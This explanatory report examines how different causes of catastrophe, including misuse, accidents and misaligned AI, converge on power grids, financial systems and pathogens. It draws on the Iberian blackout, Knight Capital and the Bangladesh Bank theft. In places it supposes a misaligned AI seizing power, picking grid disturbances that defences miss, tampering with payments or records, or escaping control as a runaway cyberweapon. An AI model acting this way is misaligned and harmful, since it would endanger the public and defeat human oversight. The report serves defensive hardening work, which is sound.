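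AI could also help a small group seize power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that this check may weaken as AI replaces human labour and judgement. Chin uses the Chilean coup of 1973 as a precedent for a sudden loss of control. The generals who overthrew Salvador Allende needed many soldiers to cooperate, but a future general with enough autonomous weapons might need far fewer.

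A coup of this kind is a partial exception because it might well involve military systems. But a lock that prevents an unauthorised launch does not constrain a commander who is already authorised to give orders. Misuse and misalignment could converge here too, since an AI might try to take power for itself, but their common endpoint would be the institutions of government. The relevant protections there include courts, legislatures and limits on who may command automated forces.

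Damage can also build up from many smaller harms. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could cause several at once, including disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lower wages, and that together they could do much more harm than the sum of their separate effects. For example, people who had stopped trusting official announcements might ignore instructions during a blackout. Hardening the grid would still help with the blackout, but it wouldn't restore that trust. Bales claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to study. If he is right, the simple model, which adds up the risk at each endpoint separately, leaves out the damage caused by interactions between harms.

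The list of endpoints also omits water and telecommunications. Power cuts can interrupt the water supply, as described earlier, but the Minnesota attackers reached water systems directly, and a long interruption to clean water could endanger a city even with the power on. When emergency lines fail, people may die who would have survived the original event, and grid operators need communications to coordinate a restart. Both are easy to add because many of the same protections apply to the computers that run them.

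New kinds of organism are harder to fit into a list of common endpoints. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Nobody has built such bacteria, but the scientists feared that they could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In that case the endpoint would be an ecosystem, and defences designed with human epidemics in mind, such as vaccines and cleaner indoor air, would not protect crops or wild species.

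### How much convergence, and for what size of harm

The evidence that different causes reach the same endpoints is best for disruptions comparable to an interruption in a town's water supply or a few days of cancelled flights. Attacks and accidents have both caused such disruptions, often with similar effects, and a misaligned agent able to break into company networks could plausibly do the same. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest US companies about $5.4 billion, which is a "severe" financial loss on the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts. They reserved "catastrophic" for losses above $100 billion, more than a million deaths, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

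At that higher level, the evidence consists of scenarios and expert opinion, which suggest that the endpoints of different causes partly overlap. Misuse and misalignment could both lead to an engineered pandemic. Misuse could start a nuclear war through a forged order, and an accident could start one through a false alarm. Any of the three causes could in principle bring down a power grid, although a misaligned AI would have the weakest motive to do so.

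None of this shows that *most* catastrophic risk passes through the four endpoints, and the survey gives some reason for doubt. Assuming governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the experts still put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for five of the 24 risks: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. The last three could do most of their damage without involving any of the four endpoints.

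The percentages may be unreliable because the participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other people, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues also concede that their thresholds for deaths, money and political damage may not be equivalent. Even if every estimate were halved, the same three risks would still be near the top of the list.

In the RAND study, misuse and misalignment are the possible causes of human extinction, and pathogens are the only one of the four endpoints that the researchers couldn't rule out as a route to it. Pandemic defences therefore have the strongest claim to protect against more than one cause when the stakes are highest. Defences for power grids and financial systems have a good claim for regional and national disruption, where accidents matter more. This convergence supports the weak conclusion, that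 hardening can lower the risk from several causes. The strong conclusion requires nearly all large-scale damage to pass through endpoints that somebody has thought to harden, and the damage from a coup or a slow loss of human influence would not pass through them.

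## Power grids: which protections work whatever the cause

Many power grid safeguards work equally well against misuse, accidents and misalignment because they respond to a measurement. A relay, for example, disconnects a line when the current gets too high, whether a storm, a tired engineer or an intruder caused the high current.

### How a grid stays in balance

*Frequency* shows whether a grid's generators are keeping up with demand. It is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. In a conventional power station, it follows the speed of a heavy spinning generator. If one station stops supplying power, the other generators make up the missing energy for the first few seconds from their own rotation, which slows them down and lowers the frequency across the whole grid.

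The speed of the fall is roughly

fall in Hz per second = *f* × *P* / (2 × *E*)

where *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the missing power and *E* is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. Suppose they hold 100 gigawatt-seconds and the grid loses 2 gigawatts (GW) of supply. Frequency then falls by 50 × 2 / 200 = 0.5 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in two seconds, unless other stations raise their output in time. The reason for the loss doesn't appear in the equation.

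Voltage is harder to manage because it differs from place to place. It depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between generators, lines and equipment in every cycle without doing any lasting work. Engineers measure it in megavars (MVAr). A local surplus raises voltage and a shortage lowers it. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) explains that the less power a line carries, the more reactive power it adds to the network, so voltage tends to rise when generation or exports fall. Generators can absorb some of the surplus, and so can *shunt reactors*, large coils that operators connect when voltage is high.

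*Protective relays* disconnect lines, transformers and generators when a measurement crosses a set limit. Operators plan for the loss of any single component, but several losses in quick succession can start a *cascade*, in which each disconnection sets off the next. An accidental cascade caused the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. According to Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* (Council on Foreign Relations), the blackout left 50 million people without power, some for four days, and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion.

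### Protections triggered by a measurement

When frequency drops to around 49 Hz in continental Europe, relays automatically begin to disconnect blocks of customers, and they disconnect more if it keeps falling. This *load shedding* reduces demand to match the remaining supply so that the rest of the grid keeps running. It works the same way whether the missing power station flooded, crashed because of bad software or went offline on an attacker's command. The main exception is when an intruder, or an AI system in the control network, can change the relays' settings.

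A grid can also split into *islands*, separate areas that each try to balance their own supply and demand. Generators on a shared grid turn in step, and a region that falls out of step can cause failures in neighbouring regions, so relays cut the lines between them. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that this kind of protection kept the Iberian blackout of April 2025 from spreading further into Europe. It did not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which became an island without enough working generation.

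If a whole grid loses power, operators have to restart it without outside electricity, which is called a *black start*. Most power stations need outside electricity to run their own pumps and controls, so operators begin with the few that don't, often hydroelectric plants with batteries or diesel engines. They use these to power nearby lines, then other stations, and reconnect customers in small steps. In 2025 this took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The official investigators recommended testing black-start plants every three years, which would be worthwhile whatever the cause of a blackout.

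But restarting the grid is safe only if whatever brought it down has stopped. Operators can assume this once a storm has passed, but not if an intruder is still in the control network and can switch things off again. In that case, they do need some idea of the cause. They also need copies of their settings from before the trouble began. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, a company with an interest in selling security, recommends in POWER that operators routinely record known-safe conditions, because attackers now need minutes to exploit a flaw and companies need months to recover.

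Spare transformers have a similar limit. A spare is as useful after sabotage as after a lightning strike, but a stock that covers ordinary failures might run out on the first day of an attack. Old transformers mostly fail one at a time, while an attacker can target several important ones at once. Knake cites a scenario in which the loss of just nine could cause widespread outages. Large transformers are heavy and often built to order, and a replacement can take more than a year to arrive.

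Manual and analogue controls protect against the widest range of causes. Knake cites a report by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which found that operators limited the damage largely by switching back to manual control after attackers cut power in parts of Ukraine in 2015. Most experts he consulted doubted that operators of the more complex American grid could do the same, and some newer equipment may have no manual controls. Knake thought the most valuable single step might be to require utilities to maintain the ability to operate manually and to practise it every year. Michael Assante, a former security chief at the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, wanted utilities to have backup tools that are analogue or connected to no network. Some functions could be built into fixed circuits that nobody can alter remotely.

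In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) recommend analogue backups against a different danger, autonomous cyberweapons that could escape the control of the state that built them. Unlike a runaway tank, which eventually runs out of fuel, a runaway program can keep copying itself. But it can't copy itself into a mechanical switch, and criminal malware or a faulty software update can't get into one either. The drawback is that analogue backups are inflexible. If a fixed circuit has the wrong setting, somebody has to drive to every site to correct it.

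### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find out why. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's worst in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessively high voltage. It does not appear to have been an attack. According to the Government of Spain (2025), an inquiry with more than 75 people working on cybersecurity found weaknesses in digital systems but no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the collapse.

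The trouble began when operators fixed a different problem. In the half hour before the blackout, power and frequency swung back and forth twice between Iberia and the rest of Europe. Operators calmed the swings by following the agreed procedure, which included connecting more lines and cutting exports to France. But with more lines each carrying less power, voltage rose. It was still within Spain's legal limit of 435 kilovolts (kV) on the main network, but that limit, higher than Portugal's 420 kV, left little room below the level at which power plants disconnect to protect themselves.

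Many of Spain's wind and solar plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that a plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 MVAr of reactive power for each megawatt (MW) it generates. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in the 48 seconds after 12:32, so the grid lost about 100 MVAr of absorption just when it needed more, and plants then began to disconnect.

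| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation in the Granada area disconnects. It had been absorbing 165 MVAr |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency is falling, and Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | The Iberian grid has collapsed |

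Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the next plant. The relays protected their own machines but spread the failure. T&D World reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules, and some plants had relays that acted at lower voltages than the rules allowed. The investigators never established why most of the plants in the last large group disconnected.

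Load shedding started as frequency fell, eventually to 48 Hz, according to Carbon Brief. ENTSO-E's panel found that load shedding could not stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature". The relays responded to a real shortage of power, but high voltage had caused that shortage. Disconnecting customers also takes load off the lines, which then add more reactive power to the network. Modern Power Systems reports that the Spanish inquiry thought load shedding may therefore have made the overvoltage worse. *The SO presents its report* (2025), from Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's main network, says the defences activated as planned but could not isolate an incident like this one.

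Albustami and Taha's simulations show how this can happen. In one test grid, disconnecting a single large load pushed the voltage at a plant past its limit within 5 milliseconds. The fastest corrective device in the model needed 20 milliseconds to begin responding, and 11 plants went offline. The simulations used standard test grids and have not yet been checked against field measurements, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number for Spain.

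Manual control, which had rescued Ukraine, was also a weakness in Spain. Spanish operators switched their shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. There was no time to connect the rest. The final report concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. A fast automatic device with fixed analogue logic would avoid both problems, since it needs no operator and no network connection.

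The official classification of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal contains no voltage violation for Spain, although high voltage caused the blackout. An extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) shows that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its reference level for 16 seconds, but the incident classification scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

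The companies involved still disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica says that conventional power stations failed to absorb the reactive power that the rules required. The Energy Institute reports that Aelec, the utilities' trade association, blames Red Eléctrica. The government said that either Red Eléctrica had scheduled too little voltage control or the scheduled plants had not delivered it. For hardening, it matters that Spain's rules required voltage protection but didn't specify how fast conventional stations had to respond, and that stations paid no penalty for missing their targets.

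### Protection against a disturbance is not protection against a cause

Load shedding takes no account of who or what caused an event, and yet it protects against some kinds of disturbance and not others. The simple model given earlier can show why this matters. Let *d* stand for a kind of disturbance, such as a loss of generation or an overvoltage. The pass-through probability for a cause *c* at the grid is then an average:

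*h*(*c*) = Σ over all *d* of *s*(*d*|*c*) × *h*(*d*)

Here *s*(*d*|*c*) is the share of events from cause *c* that take the form *d*, and *h*(*d*) is the chance that a disturbance of form *d* gets through. The cause has no effect on *h*(*d*), which is what people mean when they say a relay works the same way whatever the cause. But *h*(*c*) can differ between causes.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that load shedding lets through a tenth of generation losses and every overvoltage. If nine in ten accidents are generation losses and the rest are overvoltages, *h* for accidents is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. For an attacker who knew about the gap and caused overvoltages half the time and generation losses the other half, *h* would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The same relays with the same settings would be almost three times as likely to fail against the attacker. A misaligned agent that understood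 the grid could choose its disturbances in the same way.

A grid is equally protected whatever the cause only if its defences cover every kind of disturbance that any of the causes is likely to produce. The same repair closes a gap whether an accident exposes it by chance or an attacker goes looking for it. ENTSO-E's panel wants defence plans that deal with fast voltage changes, more plants that adjust to voltage automatically, and stricter relay settings. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the technology for this already exists. In Albustami and Taha's three most vulnerable test grids, the worst cascades took 11, 4 and 17 plants offline. When the plants controlled voltage instead of running at a fixed power factor, the figures fell to 2, 0 and 1.

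Albustami and Taha think the exact sequence of events in the blackout would have been hard to predict, but that the narrow margins, slow reactors and badly set relays were visible beforehand. This is moderately encouraging for hardening, because engineers don't have to foresee every event, though they do have to look for weaknesses that have never yet caused a blackout.

### Starting from the damage

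Another way to protect a grid is to start with the damage and work backwards. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method for this called *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering*. The owner of a plant or network first identifies the few outcomes it could not accept, such as losing the transformers that supply a city. Its staff then map the equipment, software, suppliers and people each outcome depends on. Next they assume a capable intruder is already inside and work out how the intruder could cause each outcome. Finally, engineers change the physical system so that the outcome can't happen, or at least so that a digital command alone can't cause it.

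A steam turbine, for instance, can tear itself apart if it spins too fast. A software limit on its speed helps only while the software is sound, but a mechanical device that shuts off the steam above a certain speed works even if the controller commands the turbine to go faster, whether because of a criminal, a programming error or an AI system that the owner put in charge of the plant. Unlike isolation, this protection also works against threats from inside.

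The method works best where one site has one outcome to prevent. A mechanical stop can save a turbine, but no single device could have saved the Iberian grid, where equipment belonging to hundreds of owners interacted and many relays worked exactly as their owners had set them. Anyone would list a national blackout as an unacceptable outcome, but it was hard to work out that measures to damp oscillations, a sudden drop in solar output and relays with overcautious settings could combine to cause one. An owner that studies only deliberate routes to an outcome could miss that combination, because nobody involved intended harm.

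### How large an attack would have to be

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines a catastrophic cyberattack as one that causes at least $100 billion in economic damage. It estimates that an attacker would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause that much damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

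GovAI's scenario comes to 700 million person-days without power (the number of people affected multiplied by the days they go without). A ten-thousandth of that is 70,000, the equivalent of a mid-sized town losing power for a day. Mainland Spain and Portugal have nearly 60 million people, so even if all of them had waited 16 hours for power, the Iberian blackout would have come to about 40 million person-days, roughly a seventeenth of GovAI's scenario. The dollar figures are much less certain. Knake describes an older scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London in which 93 million Americans lose power, at an estimated cost of $243 billion.

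GovAI looked at two ways an attacker could do $100 billion of damage: physically damaging critical equipment, or starting a cascading failure and prolonging it. It found no single technical step that would stop an attacker. The main constraint was organisational, the need to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. Attacks that do $10 billion of damage look qualitatively easier, and GovAI suggests they may be more useful for deciding when an AI model's abilities call for new safeguards. An AI system that let less skilled people carry out a $100 billion attack would probably pose greater dangers in other ways first.

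The shortage of skilled people may not last. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (RAND, 2026), Sulmeyer gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers can't predict their results with confidence, secrecy rules hinder them, and they don't have enough experts. He argues that AI agents will mainly relieve the lack of experts, which he considers the most important of the three. That is close to the constraint GovAI identified. If both are right, the large attack is out of reach today because attackers lack experts, and AI is easing that shortage.

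More expert labour would do less to remove the other obstacles. An attacker would have to predict the sequence of a cascade in advance, which would still be hard. ENTSO-E's 49 experts had months to study a cascade that had already happened, and they could not explain every disconnection.

Sulmeyer's argument strengthens the case for protections that an attacker has to defeat separately at each site. With such protections, a modest improvement at each site can greatly reduce the chance of a large blackout. Suppose an attacker targets 100 sites and must disable at least 50 to cause a large blackout. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, the attack succeeds about 98% of the time. If hardening lowers that chance to 40%, the attack succeeds only about 3% of the time, although 40 sites still fail on average.

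The result in that example depends mostly on the assumption that the sites are independent. If all 100 sites run the same software with the same flaw, an attack that works at one could work at all of them. AI can repeat the digital work at little cost, but it can't yet make it cheap to send an engineer to 100 substations. Mechanical stops, fixed circuits and varied equipment force an attacker to work on each site separately, so they become more valuable as expert labour gets cheaper. Varied equipment would also limit the damage from a faulty software update.

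Protections that work whatever the cause are also easier to fund. According to Knake, American utilities reported three cyber incidents to the Department of Energy in 2016, none of which affected customers, while weather caused 41 outages that cut off 5.2 million customers. The threat has grown since, with the controller attacks of 2026, though in March of that year *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. A utility that answers to a price regulator will find it easier to justify spending on spare transformers and black-start drills, which also help after storms, than on a defence that works only against hackers. These shared measures also suit GovAI's $10 billion level, which is close to the high-end estimate of what the accidental blackout of 2003 cost.

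At the $100 billion scale, the cause of an attack matters again. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, and that outside active conflict, fear of retaliation or escalation mostly holds them back. That fear would not stop a runaway cyberweapon of the kind Dubber and Lazar describe, which might keep attacking after the government that built it wanted it to stop. The grid would then have to rely on its own protections instead of deterrence.

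## Financial systems: trading halts, payment controls and recovery

Stock exchanges' best-known safeguard is the *circuit breaker*, which stops trading when prices fall too far, whatever caused the fall. But finance can also fail on a large scale in other ways. Payments can stop or go to the wrong people, and banks can lose their records of who owns what or discover that somebody has falsified them. Halting trade does little about either problem. Payments need limits and checks before the money leaves, and records need copies that intruders and faulty programs can't reach.

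### Stopping a falling market

Falling prices can set off more selling. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell to repay it, and others sell first because they expect those sales. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare this to a bank run. They call circuit breakers the standard way to contain it, but say the best design is often unclear.

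The American rules go back to 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6% in a day. The current rules use the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt can happen twice in a day, or from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

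A separate rule covers individual shares. Each share can trade only within a price band that moves with its recent price, and trading in it pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band. A mistyped order can therefore halt trading in one share without closing the market.

Regulators introduced trading limits on individual stocks after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. About one security in seven dropped by more than 10%, and some traded for a cent. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered because its lowest threshold was then a 10% fall.

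A smaller safeguard did act, in the market for *futures*, contracts whose value follows the index. At 2:45:28 the exchange company CME Group's system automatically paused trading in the main S&P 500 future for five seconds. Drum (2010), a journalist at Mother Jones, quotes the official account, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010): selling pressure eased, buyers showed more interest, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. (The CFTC and SEC are the US regulators of futures and of shares.)

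In testimony after the crash, CME Group said that futures and share prices had moved almost in step until the pause. Futures then stopped falling, it said, while shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. This comparison is some evidence that the pause helped, but one recovery after one pause could be a coincidence, and CME Group has an interest in crediting its own safeguard.

People disputed the cause for years. The regulators focused on one firm's sale of about $4 billion of futures and, according to the press coverage Drum quotes, ruled out manipulation. CME Group (2010) replied that the sale was a genuine hedge against losses elsewhere and that CME's markets had worked properly. A decade later, *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, from the American securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, listed illegal manipulation among the main causes. The crash may therefore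 have been partly accident and partly misuse, and the pause lasted five seconds whatever the cause.

The market-wide breaker got its own test in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The index reached the 7% threshold on four days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
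| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt, which is reasonable when the news is bad, because people may settle on a lower price once they have had time to absorb it. All the shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and the Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that he saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the halts approached, and that trading would probably have been fine without them.

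A market-wide halt would work the same way in a crash started by AI trading agents as in any other. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that the Bank of England warned of such a crash in mid-2026. But the halt depends on a correct index, so anyone who corrupted the index calculation could close a healthy market or keep a collapsing one open. The Working Group wanted a separate organisation to run a second, independent calculation, which would help against computer faults as well as attacks.

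### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its own circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index hit the first threshold, then hit the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the breaker closed the market after half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

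The obvious explanation is that investors rushed to sell before trading halted because they feared being unable to sell afterwards. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, because the threshold seems to pull prices towards it. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how it could happen even among investors who don't panic. In their model, the market closes once the price falls by a set percentage, such as 5%, from its starting level. Optimistic investors borrow to hold more shares. As the price nears the threshold, they sell some shares to reduce their borrowing, because after the closure they couldn't sell if the news got worse. Their selling lowers the price, which makes the closure more likely.

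At the threshold, the price reflects only the pessimists' opinion, however little of the market's wealth they own. The model also implies that if regulators choose a threshold by counting how often prices fell that far before there was a breaker, they will underestimate how often the new breaker will halt trading.

Trading in S&P 500 futures provides some evidence for the effect. Vereckey reports that Chen and his co-authors examined trades from 2013 to 2020 and found that prices became more volatile, and further sharp falls more likely, as the market approached a threshold. It is hard to know how much of this the breaker caused, since a market that has already fallen a long way is usually volatile anyway.

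The Working Group found no magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches, at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% before turning back, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold but didn't reach it. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders generally became more cautious just before the March halts. Both groups represent exchanges, which run these circuit breakers, and both relied on evidence from only a few days.

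The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In the model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, as in China after a 7% fall or in the United States after a 20% fall. Traders have much less reason to fear a 15-minute halt. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold because the index has never reached it, so the American record provides little evidence about the closure that traders would most want to avoid.

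The gap between thresholds probably matters too. In October 1997, American exchanges stopped trading after a fall of about 4.5%, reopened, and closed for the day 24 minutes later, when the fall reached about 7%. The industry decided that the thresholds had been too low and too close together and that this may have added to the selling, but China chose almost the same two thresholds 18 years later.

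Investors in China had another reason to sell that week besides the breaker. A ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January, and some analysts expected them to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). Fortune (2016) reported that the regulator's spokesman said the breaker had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

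A badly set circuit breaker can raise the pass-through probability, whether a rumour, a software fault or an attacker started the selling. This is worse for the argument about hardening than a protection that doesn't work.

### Orders and payments that should never go out

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of the trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of its eight order-sending servers but missed the eighth. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), that server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old program split customers' orders into smaller ones. It should have stopped once an order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that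 tracked how much of the order had been filled.

In about 45 minutes after the market opened on 1 August, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

In February 2016, thieves used SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions, to request $951 million from the account that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to Fortune (2016), they sent 35 orders. The New York Fed blocked 30 and paid four, worth $81 million, to a bank in the Philippines. It also paid the remaining order, for $20 million, but that money came back because the thieves had misspelled the recipient's name.

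Four ordinary controls might have limited the damage in each case.

| Control | Knight Capital | Bangladesh Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit on total value | Would have stopped the orders early | Would have capped the loss, if New York enforced it |
| Delay | Impractical for share trading | Would have given a stop order time to arrive |
| Second approval | Could have caught the missed server | Useful only from outside the compromised system |
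| Reconciliation | Would have exposed the fault almost at once | Happened after the money had gone |

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing blocked new orders when the account went over it. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limit. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. At the average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second.

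A limit works less well against a thief than against Knight's faulty server, because a thief can find out what the limit is and make several requests just below it. A misaligned AI system with access to payments could do the same. The limit also has to be somewhere the sender can't change it, which in the Bangladeshi case means at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

The New York Fed first rejected all 35 orders because they lacked required information, then approved four of them hours later, according to a Reuters story in Fortune (2016). Das and Spicer, also of Reuters, found that the orders were mostly to individuals and looked very different from Bangladesh Bank's usual payments. The word "Jupiter" triggered the strongest alarm because it happened to match the name of an unconnected shipping business. Somebody familiar with the Fed's handling of the case called it a "total fluke" that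 the thieves didn't get everything. A second approval is much more useful if the person giving it asks whether the payment makes sense.

*Reconciliation* means comparing two records of the same transactions. At Knight, comparing the orders entering and leaving the server would have revealed the problem quickly, and the SEC criticised the firm for not doing this. Bangladesh Bank's own system showed no withdrawals for the suspicious orders, according to Financial Advisor, so the bank needed another party's records. It sent a stop order by email and fax, but couldn't reach anyone in New York over the weekend. Holding large payments to new recipients until Monday would have given the bank time to discover the theft before the money left.

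Of the four controls, limits and reconciliation would have helped most in both cases, and neither requires knowing whether the cause is a thief or a bug. Knight's engineers made things worse by trying to diagnose the fault before disconnecting the servers. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers started running the old program too. Disconnecting all eight would have been the right response whatever the fault was. The SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to do that.

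These events were small compared with the $100 billion that counts as catastrophic in the expert survey described earlier. Even Knight's loss was less than half of one percent of that. Controls like these could also cause larger problems if they wrongly blocked wages and payments to food suppliers for a week, just as an attack could. Banks therefore need another way to make payments, such as a second processing site, a different network or cash.

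### Restoring records

If the account records are wrong, approving payments more carefully won't help. The usual protection is an *offline copy* of the records, disconnected from the bank's network so that neither an intruder nor a faulty program can alter it. A digital signature can show that a copy hasn't changed, as long as nobody has broken the cryptography behind it.

A bank can't choose well which backup to restore until it knows when its records were first corrupted. Suppose it copies its records every night and keeps the last 30 copies. On the 30th of the month, it discovers false balances that first appeared on the 12th. Restoring the copy from the 29th would bring the false balances back. The copy from the 11th is sound, but the bank would then have to rebuild nearly three weeks of genuine payments from other banks' records and customers' receipts.

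Staff can find the date with only a few checks. If every copy after the 12th contains the error, they can check the middle copy, discard the half that can't contain the first bad one, and repeat. Five checks are enough for 30 copies. Each check can be slow, though, because staff need an outside record to tell whether a copy is sound, unless the damage is as obvious as a scrambled database. Without that record, they could easily miss a few hundred altered balances among millions.

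Staff also have to know what corrupted the accounts. If a program calculated interest wrongly, running the same program on the restored accounts will reproduce the error. If somebody inserted fake payments, re-entering every payment since the 11th will restore the fake ones too.

Deliberate tampering with a bank's records is harder to recover from than an accident. After a faulty update, the bank can start by checking backups from around the date of the update. An intruder can make a small change and wait until every backup contains it. If the bank keeps 30 nightly backups, a falsification that goes unnoticed for more than a month may leave it with no accurate backup. Keeping some backups for years would help, but rebuilding the records from an old one would take much longer.

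Recovery can also go wrong without an attacker. In October 2011, ten months before its larger failure, Knight used test data for a weekend recovery exercise. One trading desk was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had no way to check whether its systems were relying on out-of-date information.

### When it is safe to start again

A halt of a few minutes may be enough when the problem lies in how people are trading, such as when buyers briefly disappear or a rumour spreads faster than anyone can check it. In March 2020, the market reopened without anyone having to find a culprit first.

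The same halt would not have saved Knight, because its server would have started again along with everybody else's. Somebody had to identify the machine sending the orders and disconnect it. The rest of the market could then trade safely, even if Knight took weeks to understand the fault.

The thieves who had sent 35 payment orders from Bangladesh Bank's terminals could send more, so the bank couldn't safely trust those terminals until it knew how the thieves had got in and had shut them out. In the meantime, urgent payments could still go ahead if staff confirmed each one by some other route.

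Trading is hardest to restart when the records of ownership are false. Somebody may sell shares that belong to someone else, the buyer may sell them on or borrow against them, and each trade makes the correction larger. Before reopening, the people in charge need to know when the corruption began, which accounts it affected and whether it has stopped. They can often learn the first two without knowing who did it or why. It is harder to establish that the corruption has stopped if an intruder, or an AI system with access to the accounts, might alter them again.

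None of this requires a full account of who was responsible, which can take far longer to produce than people can go without payments. On 25 November 2026, more than ten years after the theft from Bangladesh Bank, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 reported that the investigators' report on it had missed its deadline for the hundredth time.

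## Pathogens: defences that work for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

A virus spreads the same way whether it jumped from an animal, escaped from a laboratory or was released deliberately, so a filter that removes it from the air works equally well in all three cases. Natural outbreaks are by far the most common kind, and they give health services practice with the tools they would need after an attack. Other defences aim to stop an outbreak before it starts, and most of these work against only one or two of the three origins.

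### Measures that act on any outbreak, and measures that don't

Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus in a room's air, even when nobody knows which virus is there or that there is one. A hospital with enough respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) can likewise keep its staff working before anyone has identified the disease.

An ordinary test detects one pathogen chosen in advance. *Broad genetic sequencing* instead reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as sewage or swabs from travellers, and analysts search the results for anything dangerous, unfamiliar or rapidly becoming more common. This can reveal an organism that nobody thought to test for. However, finding something rare takes a lot of sequencing, so some people will already be infected by the time it is detected.

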